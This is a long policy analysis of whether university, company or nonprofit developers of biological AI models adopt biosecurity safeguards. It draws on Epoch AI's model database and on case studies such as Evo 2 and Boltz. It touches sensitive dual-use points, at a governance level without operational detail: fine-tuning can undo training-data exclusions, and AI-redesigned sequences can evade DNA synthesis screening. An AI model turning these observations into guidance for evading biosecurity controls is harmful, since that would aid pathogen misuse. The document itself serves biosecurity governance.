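# Does it matter whether a biological AI model comes from a university or a company? Predicting who adopts biosecurity safeguards

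## What the academic and corporate comparison claims, and what counts as a safeguard

Biological models are AI models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Researchers use them to predict how molecules behave and to design new ones. Some could also help a person make a virus or toxin more dangerous. Developers can lower that risk with safeguards, such as leaving hazardous sequences out of the training data, screening users' requests, or restricting access to the model. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 AI models in biology by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that only 3.2% had any documented safeguard.

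Funders, journals, standards bodies and guidance writers therefore have to judge which developers will adopt safeguards unprompted and which will need money, rules or persuasion. A common rule of thumb is to judge by sector, meaning the kind of organization a developer is, and to expect companies to be more ready to adopt safeguards than universities. If that guess is wrong, a funder may waste a grant on free servers for a firm that already runs its own, or guidance may be useless to a laboratory of six people because it assumes they have a legal department.

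### What biological models produce, and the worry about misuse

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes several tools for predicting or designing proteins. RFdiffusion accepts conditions, such as the spot on a target where a new protein should bind, and returns a three-dimensional backbone. ProteinMPNN takes a backbone and returns amino acid sequences likely to fold into it. AlphaFold2 predicts a structure from a sequence, so a researcher can use it to check a design before ordering the matching DNA from a synthesis company. ESM3 accepts sequence, structure and function keywords together. Other biological models generate stretches of genome, or estimate from a virus's sequence how easily it spreads.

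The outputs are files, harmless in themselves, but biosecurity experts worry because the same skill is often both useful and dangerous. *AI and biosecurity*, an article by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues that was led from Johns Hopkins University and published in *Science* in August 2024, gives the example that a model that designs a benign virus to carry gene therapy into cells might also design a more harmful virus that escapes the immunity people get from vaccines. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* separates this from the better-known worry that a chatbot might help a novice do what experts can already do, because a biological model might let an expert do something new.

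There is disagreement about how near that danger is. Many DNA synthesis companies check orders against known threats, but AI tools can change a threat's genetic sequence enough to get past standard screening software, according to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), a summary by a consortium of protein-design laboratories. In laboratory tests, simple proteins redesigned this way often kept their function, but enzymes failed to work. AI also does little to make a pathogen easier to produce and test, and good data linking a pathogen's genes to its virulence are scarce. The risk also varies between biological models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential. A developer whose models fall outside that group may have a good reason not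 to adopt safeguards.

### The case for expecting more of companies

Academic careers depend on open publication. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees recalls that it took years to get such committees to credit open-source software. They now reward code shared on GitHub and weights (a model's learned parameters) shared on Hugging Face. The post predicts that most would see no comparable merit in managed access, which means giving a model only to users who meet stated conditions. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that most scientific journals and many funders also require open data and tools. Several people interviewed for it had to negotiate with publishers over what to withhold.

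Cost is another barrier, and Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, calls it the most significant. A laboratory that wants to let others use its model while keeping the weights private has to offer hosted access, through a website or a programming interface (API). It must pay for servers, build the interface and maintain it for years, probably with no extra money or staff. It also has to decide which applicants to trust, and Rivera doubts that people who build models are necessarily equipped to do that.

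Bloomfield and colleagues gave three reasons why voluntary risk assessment would fall short: academic pressure to publish quickly, developers' lack of expertise in biosecurity, and the absence of a standard way to evaluate risk. Halstead argued that a voluntary norm is harder to maintain for biological tools than for chatbots, because research groups in many countries make biological tools, whereas a handful of technology companies make the leading chatbots.

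Carter and Butchello observe that many drug developers already guard their data and models as property, and that firms seeking many users often sort them into tiers, with stricter conditions for fuller access. They add that larger organisations have the computing power, the legal support and the procedures for checking who a user is. In *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, Yassif, Teran and Palmer write that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have use policies, evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). These safeguards are imperfect but widely used, while almost nothing equivalent exists for biological models.

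### Weak points in the comparison

Yassif and colleagues compare frontier LLMs, the most capable general-purpose language models, with biological models, so the kind of model changes along with the kind of developer. Much of this case is therefore less about universities and companies than about the models themselves. Curtis and colleagues point out that a chatbot can sometimes detect bad intent in the wording of a request, while a string of amino acids carries no sign of what the user wants it for. A structure-prediction model that withheld some structures would also be failing at its main job. So neither a university nor a company can simply copy a chatbot's refusals onto a protein model. Yassif and colleagues have built an early alternative, which checks the protein that a user wants a new design to bind and flags harmful targets. Part of the gap in safeguards may exist because nobody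 had made suitable tools.

The argument from resources is mostly about size. The interviewees who told Carter and Butchello that they could host very large models, handle the legal work and verify users were from US national laboratories, which belong to the government. Those who raised hosting and legal fees were from smaller organisations. On this evidence, a startup with eight employees may have more in common with a university group than with Google. Two of the three reasons Bloomfield and colleagues give, missing expertise and missing standards, also apply to any developer, and they call for rules that bind private companies as well as publicly funded laboratories.

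Some academics decline to restrict their models because they think the risk is too small to justify it. Rivera holds that managed access is disproportionate for current design tools because nobody has specified which capabilities it should guard against, though later tools may warrant it. A funder who offers free hosting may help laboratories that cannot afford servers, but will not persuade scientists who see no point in the restriction. Evidence of a specific danger might persuade them.

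Companies' motives for restricting a model are hard to establish. Curtis and colleagues surveyed protein designers in and around Rosetta Commons, and most respondents did not believe the safety reasons that developers had given for limiting access. Two Google DeepMind models drew scepticism. The company withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations, citing potentially unsafe uses. *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code. After an open letter of protest, a DeepMind employee announced that the weights would follow within six months, and critics asked why the company had held them back at all. The survey documents distrust, but it is poor evidence of what DeepMind intended, because the respondents had a stake in open tools. A restriction that protects a product can look exactly like one that reduces misuse, so anyone counting safeguards needs a rule for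 such cases.

### Risk assessment, capability evaluation and safeguard

People use the word "safeguard" for several different acts. A risk assessment is a documented review, before release, of how someone could misuse a model. It might involve threat modelling or a consultation with biosecurity experts. A capability evaluation tests whether the model can perform a task that matters for misuse, such as generating pathogen sequences. Both produce knowledge, whereas a safeguard changes the model or the terms on which people use it. An assessment may lead to a safeguard or to the conclusion that the model needs none.

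Signatories to the voluntary commitments on responsible protein design can keep all of them without ever adopting a safeguard. Members of Rosetta Commons and the Institute for Protein Design led the effort in March 2024, and Rivera counted 186 signatories in April 2025. Signatories promised, among other things, to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities before release, but they accepted limits on access only for systems with identified, meaningful and unresolved risks.

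Epoch AI wrote instructions for extracting this information from scientific papers. Acknowledging that a model could do harm does not count as a safeguard, and neither does stating that the benefits outweigh the risks. Ordinary data cleaning, or removing data for copyright reasons, does not count as data exclusion. The table below follows the same approach and adds the rules on access needed for the rest of the discussion.

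| What the developer documents | Example | How it counts here |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of risk | The developers write that the benefits outweigh the dangers | Nothing |
| Risk assessment | Outside experts review misuse scenarios before release | Assessment |
| Capability evaluation | Testers try to get pathogen sequences out of the model | Evaluation |
| Data exclusion | The developers remove viruses that infect humans from the training data | Safeguard |
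| Refusal training or screening | A filter blocks hazardous requests or outputs | Safeguard |
| Managed access | Users must prove an affiliation or a purpose, to prevent misuse | Safeguard |
| Hosted access for commercial reasons only | A firm sells use of the model and keeps the weights as a trade secret | Nothing |

The last row is debatable. Carter and Butchello treat hosted access as a way of lowering risk because the host keeps control of the model and can monitor its use, though a host may choose not to. Counting every paid website as a safeguard would decide the comparison in companies' favour before anyone had checked what they do about misuse.

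Epoch AI also counted documented safeguards without judging whether they work. It relied mainly on published papers, so its counts can miss measures that developers took but never wrote up, and it acknowledges limited insight into the models that drug and biotechnology companies build for themselves. Some of the safeguards it found do little. Evo's developers trained the model on the genomes of microbes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and then published the weights. Within weeks, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses came from a benign family, but the same method would work on others.

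Excluding data still has an effect. Rivera notes that the published version of ESM3, whose developers had removed viral proteins from its training data, was markedly worse at predicting the fitness of viruses than a comparable version trained without the filter. Anyone who wants to restore that ability has to find suitable data and know how to use it. Both sets of developers count as adopters, and a simple count does not distinguish them from a company that checks every user.

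### An invented laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model that scores how likely two proteins are to bind. Before release, the head of the laboratory asks a virologist and the university's biosafety officer to check the model against a published list of misuse scenarios. They spend two afternoons on it, find none that the model would make easier, and write a three-page memo. The laboratory then posts the code, training data and weights online for anyone to download, and describes the review in an appendix to its paper.

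Whether the laboratory adopted a safeguard by assessing its model depends on which of Epoch AI's definitions is used. The extraction instructions list risk assessment and evaluation before release among the types of safeguard, which makes the laboratory an adopter. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, from an earlier round of the work, also lists risk evaluations alongside data filtering and access controls. The newer survey's findings, however, report assessments and evaluations separately from safeguards, which they describe as measures such as filtering outputs, restricting access and curating training data. By that definition, the laboratory has not adopted a safeguard.

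A company with a similar model might carry out no review, but host the model and check each user's employer because it fears misuse. Under the definition in Epoch AI's findings, only the company counts as an adopter. The extraction instructions have no category for restrictions on access, so a reader who applied them literally would mark the laboratory as the adopter and record nothing for the company. Switching from the definition to the instructions would therefore be enough to reverse the order of the two sectors.

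It would be odd to blame the laboratory, which has done what Carter and Butchello recommend, with more care than most. They sort biological tools into four levels of risk, and their example of the lowest level is a model that scores whether a protein will interact with other molecules. They would release such a tool in full to everyone.

From here on, a developer counts as adopting a safeguard when a public document describes a concrete measure that limits what a particular model can produce or controls who uses it and how. The measure must be in force, and the developer must give misuse as at least one reason for it. Risk assessments and capability evaluations count separately, as signs that a developer has looked for risks. The invented laboratory therefore assessed risk but did not adopt a safeguard. DeepMind's decision to withhold the AlphaMissense weights counts as a safeguard, even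 if the company also had other reasons.

This definition takes developers' stated reasons at face value, which favours those who write about security, and it ignores how strong a safeguard is. It also makes raw adoption rates easy to misread. If universities publish many harmless models, their rate will be low for that reason alone, and it will be weak evidence of how the same people would handle a dangerous one.

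### Other possible predictors

Sector may be the wrong way to predict safeguards. The label often reflects little more than where a paper's authors work. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, for example, assigns sector by author affiliation and calls a model a collaboration when at least 30% of the authors come from industry and at least 30% from academia. Three other facts about a developer might predict safeguards better.

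Release strategy is the developer's choice of what to publish, what to host and what to keep private. It could matter more than sector because a developer that has published its weights can no longer check users or enforce a filter. Business model is how the developer earns, or expects to earn, money from its models. A firm that sells access has a reason to know its customers, which a firm that gives its weights away may lack. Funding source is who pays for the work, whether government, philanthropy, investors or a parent company. Funders can make safeguards a condition of their support or cover the cost of running them.

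## Deciding whose model it is

Comparing safeguards by sector requires assigning each model to a sector, and people who worked on the same model can differ about whose it is. Evo 2, which predicts and generates DNA sequences, came out in February 2025. In *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, names its own scientists and those of the chip company NVIDIA as the developers, with collaborators at Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco. Costa, writing for NVIDIA in *Massive Foundation Model for Biomolecular Sciences Now Available via NVIDIA BioNeMo*, says that Arc and Stanford led the work. On the model's catalogue page, *arc / evo2-40b* (2025), NVIDIA states that it neither owns nor developed the model.

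The team behind Evo 2 is a mixed developer, meaning one whose legal form, staff, money or computing power come from more than one sector. Any single label for such a team leaves something out, and which label it gets can depend on small details. For example, if a paper had 50 authors, 14 from a chip company and the rest from universities, industry's share would be 28%, and the model would miss Epoch AI's 30% threshold for collaborations. If one of the university authors worked for the chip company instead, the model would count as a collaboration, even if every decision about its training and release stayed the same.

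Epoch AI found safeguards for only about 38 models, so moving a few mixed developers from one category to another could noticeably change the comparison.

A more practical problem is that the label doesn't show who could introduce or require a safeguard. The people who assemble the training data can leave sequences out. Whoever runs the servers can screen requests, and a funder or a supplier of computing power can refuse to help until it sees a risk assessment. In a mixed developer, these may all be different organisations, and someone who wants a safeguard needs to know which to approach.

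### Five facts to record

The alternative is to record five facts about a model and keep them separate. They need a date, because developers change.

1. Legal form. Find the organisation that issues the licence or the terms of use, and note whether it is a university, a company, a nonprofit institute or a government laboratory.
2. Employers of the authors. List every affiliation on the paper, and count a person with two posts under both.
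3. Source of money. Acknowledgements, launch announcements and investors' statements usually reveal who paid for salaries and experiments.
4. Source of computing power. Note who supplied the machines for the main training run, and whether that organisation sold, lent or gave the time. A supplier may also send engineers, and may not appear among the funders at all.
5. Distributors. List every place where a user can download the weights or run the model, and who controls each one.

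The next step is to ask, for each safeguard, which organisation put it in place and which others could have done so. If all five facts point to the same sector, the ordinary label is enough, but for Evo 2 they do not.

| Fact | Evo 2 | Label from this fact alone |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Arc Institute, an independent nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Employers | Arc, NVIDIA, Stanford, UC Berkeley, UC San Francisco and others | Collaboration |
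| Money | Arc, which began with $650 million from its founding donors | Nonprofit |
| Computing power | More than 2,000 processors on NVIDIA's cloud service | Company |
| Distributors | Arc, NVIDIA and other platforms | Nonprofit and company |

Even these entries are simplified. Arc's core investigators can also hold university posts, as Costa explains. Patrick Hsu, a senior author of the Evo 2 paper, co-founded Arc and is an assistant professor at Berkeley, so a survey with only academic and industry categories could reasonably count him as an academic. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, spent part of a sabbatical working on how to process very long sequences, so a frontier LLM company was also involved in the model.

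NVIDIA's role is the hardest to classify. The company gave the scientists access to its cloud, which ran on Amazon's servers, and its engineers helped train the model at that scale. Costa, who is NVIDIA's director of digital biology and an author of the paper, does not say who paid for the computing. When the Arc Institute announced the partnership, it described shared expertise, computing power and distribution, and mentioned no biosecurity conditions. The notice in NVIDIA's catalogue should not count for much against treating the model as NVIDIA's. The same wording appears on the catalogue page for *mit / boltz2*, a model that began at MIT, and looks like a standard statement about ownership.

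### Evo 2's safeguards

Arc's main safeguard is data exclusion. In its 2025 announcement, Arc wrote that the team had left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, and had ensured that the model would not give productive answers to queries about them. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), an update marking the paper's publication in *Nature*, says more narrowly that the team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. The later description is safer to rely on because many pathogens are bacteria, and bacterial genomes make up a large part of the training data.

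In the update, Arc also reports that the exclusion made the model worse at modelling human viruses and at making predictions about them. In red-teaming, the sequences that Evo 2 generated for proteins of pathogenic viruses were "effectively random" because the model had little relevant data to draw on. It does not recognise and refuse dangerous requests, as a chatbot might. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governance, takes the *Nature* paper's results as evidence that the choice of training data shapes what a model can do. It adds that outsiders cannot easily evaluate what a developer might gain from private or state-controlled data.

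There is less evidence of a risk assessment. According to Curtis and colleagues, the team behind the first Evo model consulted experts in fields such as epidemiology after the main training run, and considered misuse alongside health inequity and environmental harm. For Evo 2, Arc credits Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and her laboratory with helping the team develop and deploy the model responsibly. Arc's announcement does not list the misuse scenarios they considered, so on its own it is evidence of advice but not of a full assessment. Hernandez-Boussard is also an author of the Evo 2 paper, so the advice came from within the project, though from outside Arc. Another author, Jaspreet Pannu, co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article that called for governance of biological models.

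Arc placed no restriction on who may use the model. It released the weights, the training data and the code for training and running Evo 2, and the publication in *Nature* did not change that. By the time of the update, people had downloaded the model more than 88,000 times from GitHub and more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face. Anyone who has a copy can train it further. Arc's researchers further trained it on thousands of genomes of phages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. That research was legitimate, but further training could also weaken the exclusion, as other scientists showed with the first Evo.

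Distributors could have added their own safeguards. NVIDIA hosts Evo 2 as well as offering it for download, so it could screen requests to the hosted version. Its catalogue page has a general note that developers should address unforeseen misuse, but does not mention screening or the viruses excluded from the training data. Microsoft's Azure catalogue also lists the model, as NVIDIA's *Evo2 40b NIM microservice* (2025). The public record therefore shows a safeguard from the team that trained Evo 2, but none added by the companies that distribute it.

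### Boltz, before and after it became a company

Boltz went from a university project to a company in little more than a year. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Jameel Clinic Research Affiliate Gabriele Corso Named to MIT Technology Review’s 2026* (2026), it began in 2024, when Gabriele Corso and Jeremy Wohlwend were doctoral students at MIT and Saro Passaro was a research scientist there. They wanted an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3 and released Boltz-1 with its code, weights and training data. Boltz-2 followed in 2025 and also predicts how strongly molecules bind. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT releases breakthrough protein-binding affinity model*, the developers by then included staff from Recursion, a drug-discovery company. The team used Recursion's BioHive supercomputer and again released the code and weights, according to NVIDIA.

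In January 2026 the three founders launched Boltz as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. TechRepublic's *Boltz Bags $28M Funding and Pfizer Partnership for Biomolecular AI Boost* reported the investment and the agreement with Pfizer on the same day. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) adds that Boltz will train models on Pfizer's proprietary data.

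Boltz is an interesting case for anyone who expects companies to adopt safeguards more readily, because its legal form changed while its founders and line of research stayed the same. The company also has new means of control. In June 2026 it opened an API for Boltz-2 and its newer models, BoltzMol-1 and BoltzProt-1, with prices starting at $0.025 per prediction, according to LabCritics' *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1 and the Boltz API* (2026).

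Neither the terms for that API, which Boltz (2026) last updated in May, nor Boltz's supplemental terms contain anything specific to biosecurity, such as a clause on biological weapons or sequence screening. Customers must open an account, obey the law, and not conceal their identity when they request access. Boltz may suspend anyone who breaks the terms or whose use poses a security risk to the service or to other customers. People on several US sanctions and export lists, including one concerned with weapons proliferation, may not use the service. The export clause comes closest to a safeguard, but it does not meet the definition because Boltz bases it on export law, not on concern about what its models could help someone make.

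Some of the company's promises to customers might even hinder screening. Boltz models are also available through Benchling, whose software many laboratories use to manage their research. In Benchling's *Third-Party Model Terms* (2026), Boltz promises to process a customer's inputs only to produce outputs, and to keep neither for more than 30 days. Drug companies have good reason to want this, since an unpublished sequence can be a valuable secret. Read literally, though, the promise leaves little room to check a sequence against a list of toxins, and an investigator who arrived two months after an incident would find no record of the sequence. Benchling has its own acceptable use policy but accepts no duty to monitor the models.

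The company's legal commitment to a public purpose does not help much either. In *Science at the speed of inference*, published on the site of a16z, one of its investors, Boltz explains that it became a public benefit corporation to advance research and make it accessible. A developer that sees access as its public mission has, if anything, a reason to avoid restrictions. But a nonprofit can still impose them. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits violating biosecurity standards and reserves the nonprofit's right to monitor users.

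All of this evidence comes from contracts. Data exclusion would normally appear in a paper or a model's documentation, so a funder judging Boltz would need to read those too. Some of the company's models may also need safeguards less than others. Boltz-2 predicts structures and binding, which is close to the work that Carter and Butchello place in their lowest risk level. BoltzProt-1 designs new proteins and would need a separate assessment.

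### OpenFold and the Institute for Protein Design

OpenFold is a consortium of academic laboratories and companies that builds open models for predicting protein structure. A corporate member might contribute money, staff and processors, so the procedure requires the membership list as well as the consortium's name. Teran reports that OpenFold has released preview models and all of its training data, and regards this as an exception to a trend towards private datasets. OpenFold cannot control who uses data that anyone can download, but it could have removed hazardous sequences or assessed the risks before release. Teran does not say whether it did either, so the right entry for OpenFold's safeguards is "unknown" rather than "none".

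RFdiffusion can be classified as either a university's model or a mixed consortium's, depending on the source. The Institute for Protein Design, which released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software in December 2025, is legally part of the University of Washington. But Curtis and colleagues describe the original RFdiffusion as a product of Rosetta Commons, a consortium that now includes more than 100 academic and private-sector laboratories. David Baker, who directs the institute, founded the consortium in 2003 with former members of his laboratory.

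Companies that grew out of the institute need separate entries. Xaira Therapeutics, which Baker co-founded, has its own investors and management, so the institute's habit of open release is poor evidence of what Xaira does with its models.

The 2024 commitments on responsible protein design do not settle whether the institute's own models have safeguards. In December 2024, Curtis and colleagues listed the efforts they knew of to evaluate or reduce a biological model's potential for misuse. They named the first Evo, AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Protein Set Transformer, a model for studying viral genomes, but not RFdiffusion or ProteinMPNN. The omission is weak evidence that those two had no safeguards, because they are the community's own tools and its members would probably have known of any. The list is too old to cover RFdiffusion3, for which the entry is again "unknown".

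Protein Set Transformer complicates the usual comparison because it came from a university. Its developers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calculated what share of the viruses in their training data infect humans and other mammals, and how many sequences were on official watchlists. They also asked independent experts to consider the model's impact before releasing the code and weights. They described their risk assessment more specifically than Arc did in its announcement of Evo 2, but they then restricted nothing.

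### What the Rosetta Commons survey can show

One place to look for a difference between academic and corporate scientists is the survey that Curtis and colleagues ran for their response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They put a QR code on an auditorium screen at a Rosetta Commons meeting in Denmark in November 2024, and later shared the survey on the consortium's Slack workspace. About three-quarters of the responses came in during the meeting, and most respondents were from Europe. Between 48 and 54 people answered each question.

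Most respondents were at least moderately familiar with biosecurity and felt confident that they could evaluate the risks of their own work. This fits poorly with the view of Bloomfield and colleagues that model developers lack expertise in biosecurity, though the respondents' confidence doesn't show that they can evaluate those risks well. About half had seen at least one published article whose safety or security implications concerned them. Opinions varied widely on whether such concerns sometimes justify limiting access to protein design tools, even though respondents distrusted developers' stated reasons.

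The survey also had an open question about how people had evaluated biosecurity in practice. Some described checks on individual proteins they had designed, such as whether a protein was toxic or could cause allergic reactions. Nobody gave an example of assessing a whole model. Curtis and colleagues caution that they did not aim the survey at developers, so many respondents may use such models without developing them.

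The published survey results include no breakdown by sector. Rosetta Commons has members in both universities and companies, and the charts show respondents' geography but not their employers, so the survey cannot show whether academics or company scientists are warier of restrictions. Opinions varied widely within this one research community, so membership in it is a poor guide to whether a scientist would accept limits on access.

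### What legal form still decides

A good argument for keeping the sector label anyway is that regulators need someone to hold responsible, and they cannot inspect or fine a list of co-authors. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary agreements alone to protect research participants or to ensure that live Ebola virus is handled safely. If governments extend formal oversight to biological models, they will have to name the organisations that must comply, and a company, a university and an informal group of researchers are very different to regulate.

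Since Boltz incorporated, its customers have dealt with a Delaware company that a court can order to pay damages. Its contract caps its total liability at twelve months of the customer's fees, and requires the customer to cover the company's losses from claims over how the customer uses the outputs. Boltz-1 users had no such company to deal with, because an MIT team gave the model away before the company existed. Incorporation did not give Boltz any control over the copies of Boltz-1 already in circulation.

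However, legal duties do not always depend on an organization's legal form. Teran describes a bill that two US senators introduced in February 2026, which would make organizations screen orders and verify customers' identities because they provide synthetic DNA. Teran also cites a White House executive order of November 2025 that requires strict data-access rules for collaborators from outside the federal government, a duty that arises from working with the government.

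Sector is therefore more useful for deciding whom to hold responsible than for predicting who will adopt safeguards voluntarily. When organizations from different sectors develop a model together, responsibility may also have to be divided. For Evo 2, a rule about training data would fall mainly on Arc, while a rule about screening requests would fall on NVIDIA and anyone else who hosts the model. Neither rule would affect copies that people have already downloaded.

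## Comparing universities, companies and nonprofits by the numbers

Case studies such as Evo 2 and Boltz cannot show how common safeguards are in each sector. The largest public count is the database that Epoch AI released in April 2026. Companies made most of the models with safeguards in that database, but most of those company models are chatbots. Without frontier LLMs, only about 17 models in the database have a safeguard, which is too few to rank universities, companies and nonprofits with any confidence.

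### How 34,000 papers became 1,196 models

Sentinel Bio, which had funded an earlier round of the work, commissioned the database to cover AI models in biology released since September 2024. Epoch AI searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which index academic papers, and ChemRxiv, which hosts chemistry preprints. The search returned roughly 34,000 candidates.

Staff used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to classify each paper as yes, no or maybe, based on whether its title and abstract described the training of a relevant model. They kept the maybes because losing a relevant paper would have been worse than reading an irrelevant one. Software failed to retrieve the full texts of 643 papers, so staff downloaded 478 by hand and left out the other 165, which they would have had to buy individually. A language model then screened the full texts.

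Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, extracted details of each AI model from the remaining papers, including its training data, availability and any safeguards. Of the 1,196 models in the final database, 1,124 have only this automatic annotation. A researcher reviewed the other 72, which Epoch AI calls notable. A model could qualify as notable if it had well-known developers, more than 1,000 GitHub stars, more than 100 citations or a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, and staff could add others at their discretion.

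Staff also checked every entry where the software had reported a safeguard, but not every entry where it had found none. This removed false positives but left any missed safeguards uncorrected. If the software missed a safeguard in just 1% of the roughly 1,100 automatically annotated models it recorded as having none, the total of 17 adopters would be about 11 too low.

The database lists models rather than developers, and it gives official small and large versions of a model separate entries even when they come from the same paper. A laboratory that filtered its training data once could therefore appear as two or three adopters, and the 17 models may reflect fewer than 17 separate decisions.

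Universities produced the vast majority of the models, followed by research institutes and then corporations. Corporations are far more prominent among the notable models, partly because that group contains so many frontier LLMs. Epoch AI suggests that the most visible and influential models tend to come from industry.

### What is left without frontier LLMs

Overall, 3.2% of models have a documented safeguard, 2.5% have a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% have a reported evaluation of risky capabilities. The safeguard rate is 95% for frontier LLMs but 1.4% for the other models.

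Epoch AI published only rounded percentages, so the counts in this table are inferred from them, but they are very likely correct. Only 38 models out of 1,196 would round to 3.2%. Splitting those 38 into 21 of 22 frontier LLMs and 17 of 1,174 other models fits both of the other rates. It also fits the percentages for particular kinds of safeguard. For example, the 65% and 35% given for biology-specific models match 11 and 6 out of 17.

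| Group | Models | With a safeguard | With a risk assessment | With a capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier LLMs | 22 | 21 (95%) | 18 (82%) | 19 (86%) |
| All other models | 1,174 | 17 (1.4%) | 12 (1.0%) | 9 (0.8%) |
| Whole database | 1,196 | 38 (3.2%) | 30 (2.5%) | 28 (2.3%) |

Large companies dominate the development of frontier LLMs, so a count of the whole database by sector gives companies about 21 safeguarded models before any protein or DNA models are included. Those 21 models are little help in predicting how a biotechnology company will behave.

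Outside the frontier LLMs, more models have a safeguard than a risk assessment, so at least five of the 17 must have a safeguard without a documented assessment. A funder who asks only for an applicant's past risk assessments could miss developers who filtered their data or restricted their model without writing up a formal review.

Some of the 1,174 other models are research agents rather than biological models in the strict sense. These programs often use a chatbot to search the literature or plan experiments. One example is Google's AI Co-Scientist, which Epoch AI names alongside Evo 2 as a system whose developers assessed risks before release. An agent may also inherit refusals from the chatbot it runs on. If some of the 17 adopters are agents, then fewer than 17 models trained mainly on biological data have safeguards.

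Other publications cite similar figures, but these are probably not independent confirmation. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 biological models had safeguards. Those models are almost certainly from the same database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that 3% of 375 tools had safeguards, which resembles the result of fewer than 3% in Epoch AI's earlier dataset.

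The change from 3% to 1.4% is not evidence of a decline, because the earlier dataset covered different models and counted risk evaluations as safeguards.

### Well-known models have more safeguards

About 25 of the 72 notable models (35%) have safeguards. If all 22 frontier LLMs are among the notable models, they account for 21 of those 25. That leaves about 4 of the other 50 notable models with safeguards, or 8%. Of the 1,124 less prominent models, about 13 have safeguards, or 1.2%.

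These counts depend on the assumption that every frontier LLM is notable. Epoch AI does not state this, but its list of noteworthy developers includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the assumption is probably close to right. If it is wrong, correcting it would be more likely to widen the gap than to close it. For instance, if two safeguarded frontier LLMs were outside the notable group, 6 of the 52 remaining notable models (12%) would have safeguards.

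The rate for notable models is about seven times the rate for the rest. The counts are small, so the size of the difference is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 20 times), but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Closer reading might explain some of the difference, because a researcher reviewed the papers on notable models and software reviewed the rest. But it could explain the whole difference only if the software missed about 77 safeguards while finding 13, which is hard to believe.

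Prominent developers may adopt more safeguards because they have more staff, attract more criticism or build more capable models. Epoch AI observed in its earlier dataset that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. Both models came from companies, so sector could also explain the pattern. Evo 2 fits that explanation less well because its origins are mixed across sectors.

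Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 are probably two of the four notable adopters. A nonprofit led Evo 2 and a company built ESM3, which is too little evidence to rank the sectors. In these data, a model's prominence predicts safeguard adoption better than its developer's legal form does, though it is unclear which aspect of prominence matters.

### How two labels can change the answer

Nobody appears to have published which sectors produced the 17 models with safeguards. In an invented example, companies made 174 of the 1,174 models, and 5 of those have safeguards. Universities, nonprofits and government laboratories made the other 1,000, of which 12 have safeguards. The adoption rates would then be 2.9% for companies and 1.2% for the other groups combined, so company models would be 2.4 times as likely to have safeguards.

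If two of the five company adopters were mixed developers, a second reader might label them as nonprofits, for example because a nonprofit institute issued the licence while most of the authors worked for a company. Companies would then have 3 adopters among 172 models, and everyone else would have 14 among 1,002. This relabelling alone would lower the ratio to about 1.25.

If the second reader instead moves two adopters from the other group to companies, the ratio rises to about 4. The first row of the next table adds the 22 frontier LLMs to the company column, on the assumption that companies made all of them.

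| Invented scenario | Companies with safeguards | All others with safeguards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier LLMs included | 26 of 196 (13.3%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 11 |
| Frontier LLMs left out | 5 of 174 (2.9%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 2.4 |
| Two company adopters relabelled as nonprofits | 3 of 172 (1.7%) | 14 of 1,002 (1.4%) | 1.25 |
| Two other adopters relabelled as companies | 7 of 176 (4.0%) | 10 of 998 (1.0%) | 4.0 |

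Even if everyone agreed on the labels, the difference could be due to chance. For the split with a ratio of 2.4, the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 6.7, so companies might be anywhere from slightly less likely to far more likely to adopt safeguards. With ten times as many models and adopters in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 1.7 and 3.3, and a real difference would be much easier to recognise.

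The rates matter more to a funder than the ratio between them. At 2.9%, about 97 of every 100 company models would have no documented safeguard. A funder who knew only that an applicant was a company, and that its model was not a frontier LLM, should expect to find no safeguards in place. The same would be true of a university, so it makes sense to ask both kinds of applicant what safeguards they have.

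### What the public data leave out

Sorting the public database by sector cannot replace the invented split with a real one, because Epoch AI has redacted the information on safeguards. Researchers and others with a legitimate interest can request the redacted information. The accompanying report does not break down safeguard rates by sector either.

Even the full file lists organizations for only about 72% of the models (865 of 1,196). If adopters lack this information as often as other models do, about 5 of the 17 have no recorded organization, which is more than enough to reverse the invented result. Epoch AI took the records from papers, so they can also omit some of the institutions behind a model. A model developed by several kinds of institution may then appear to come from a university or a company alone.

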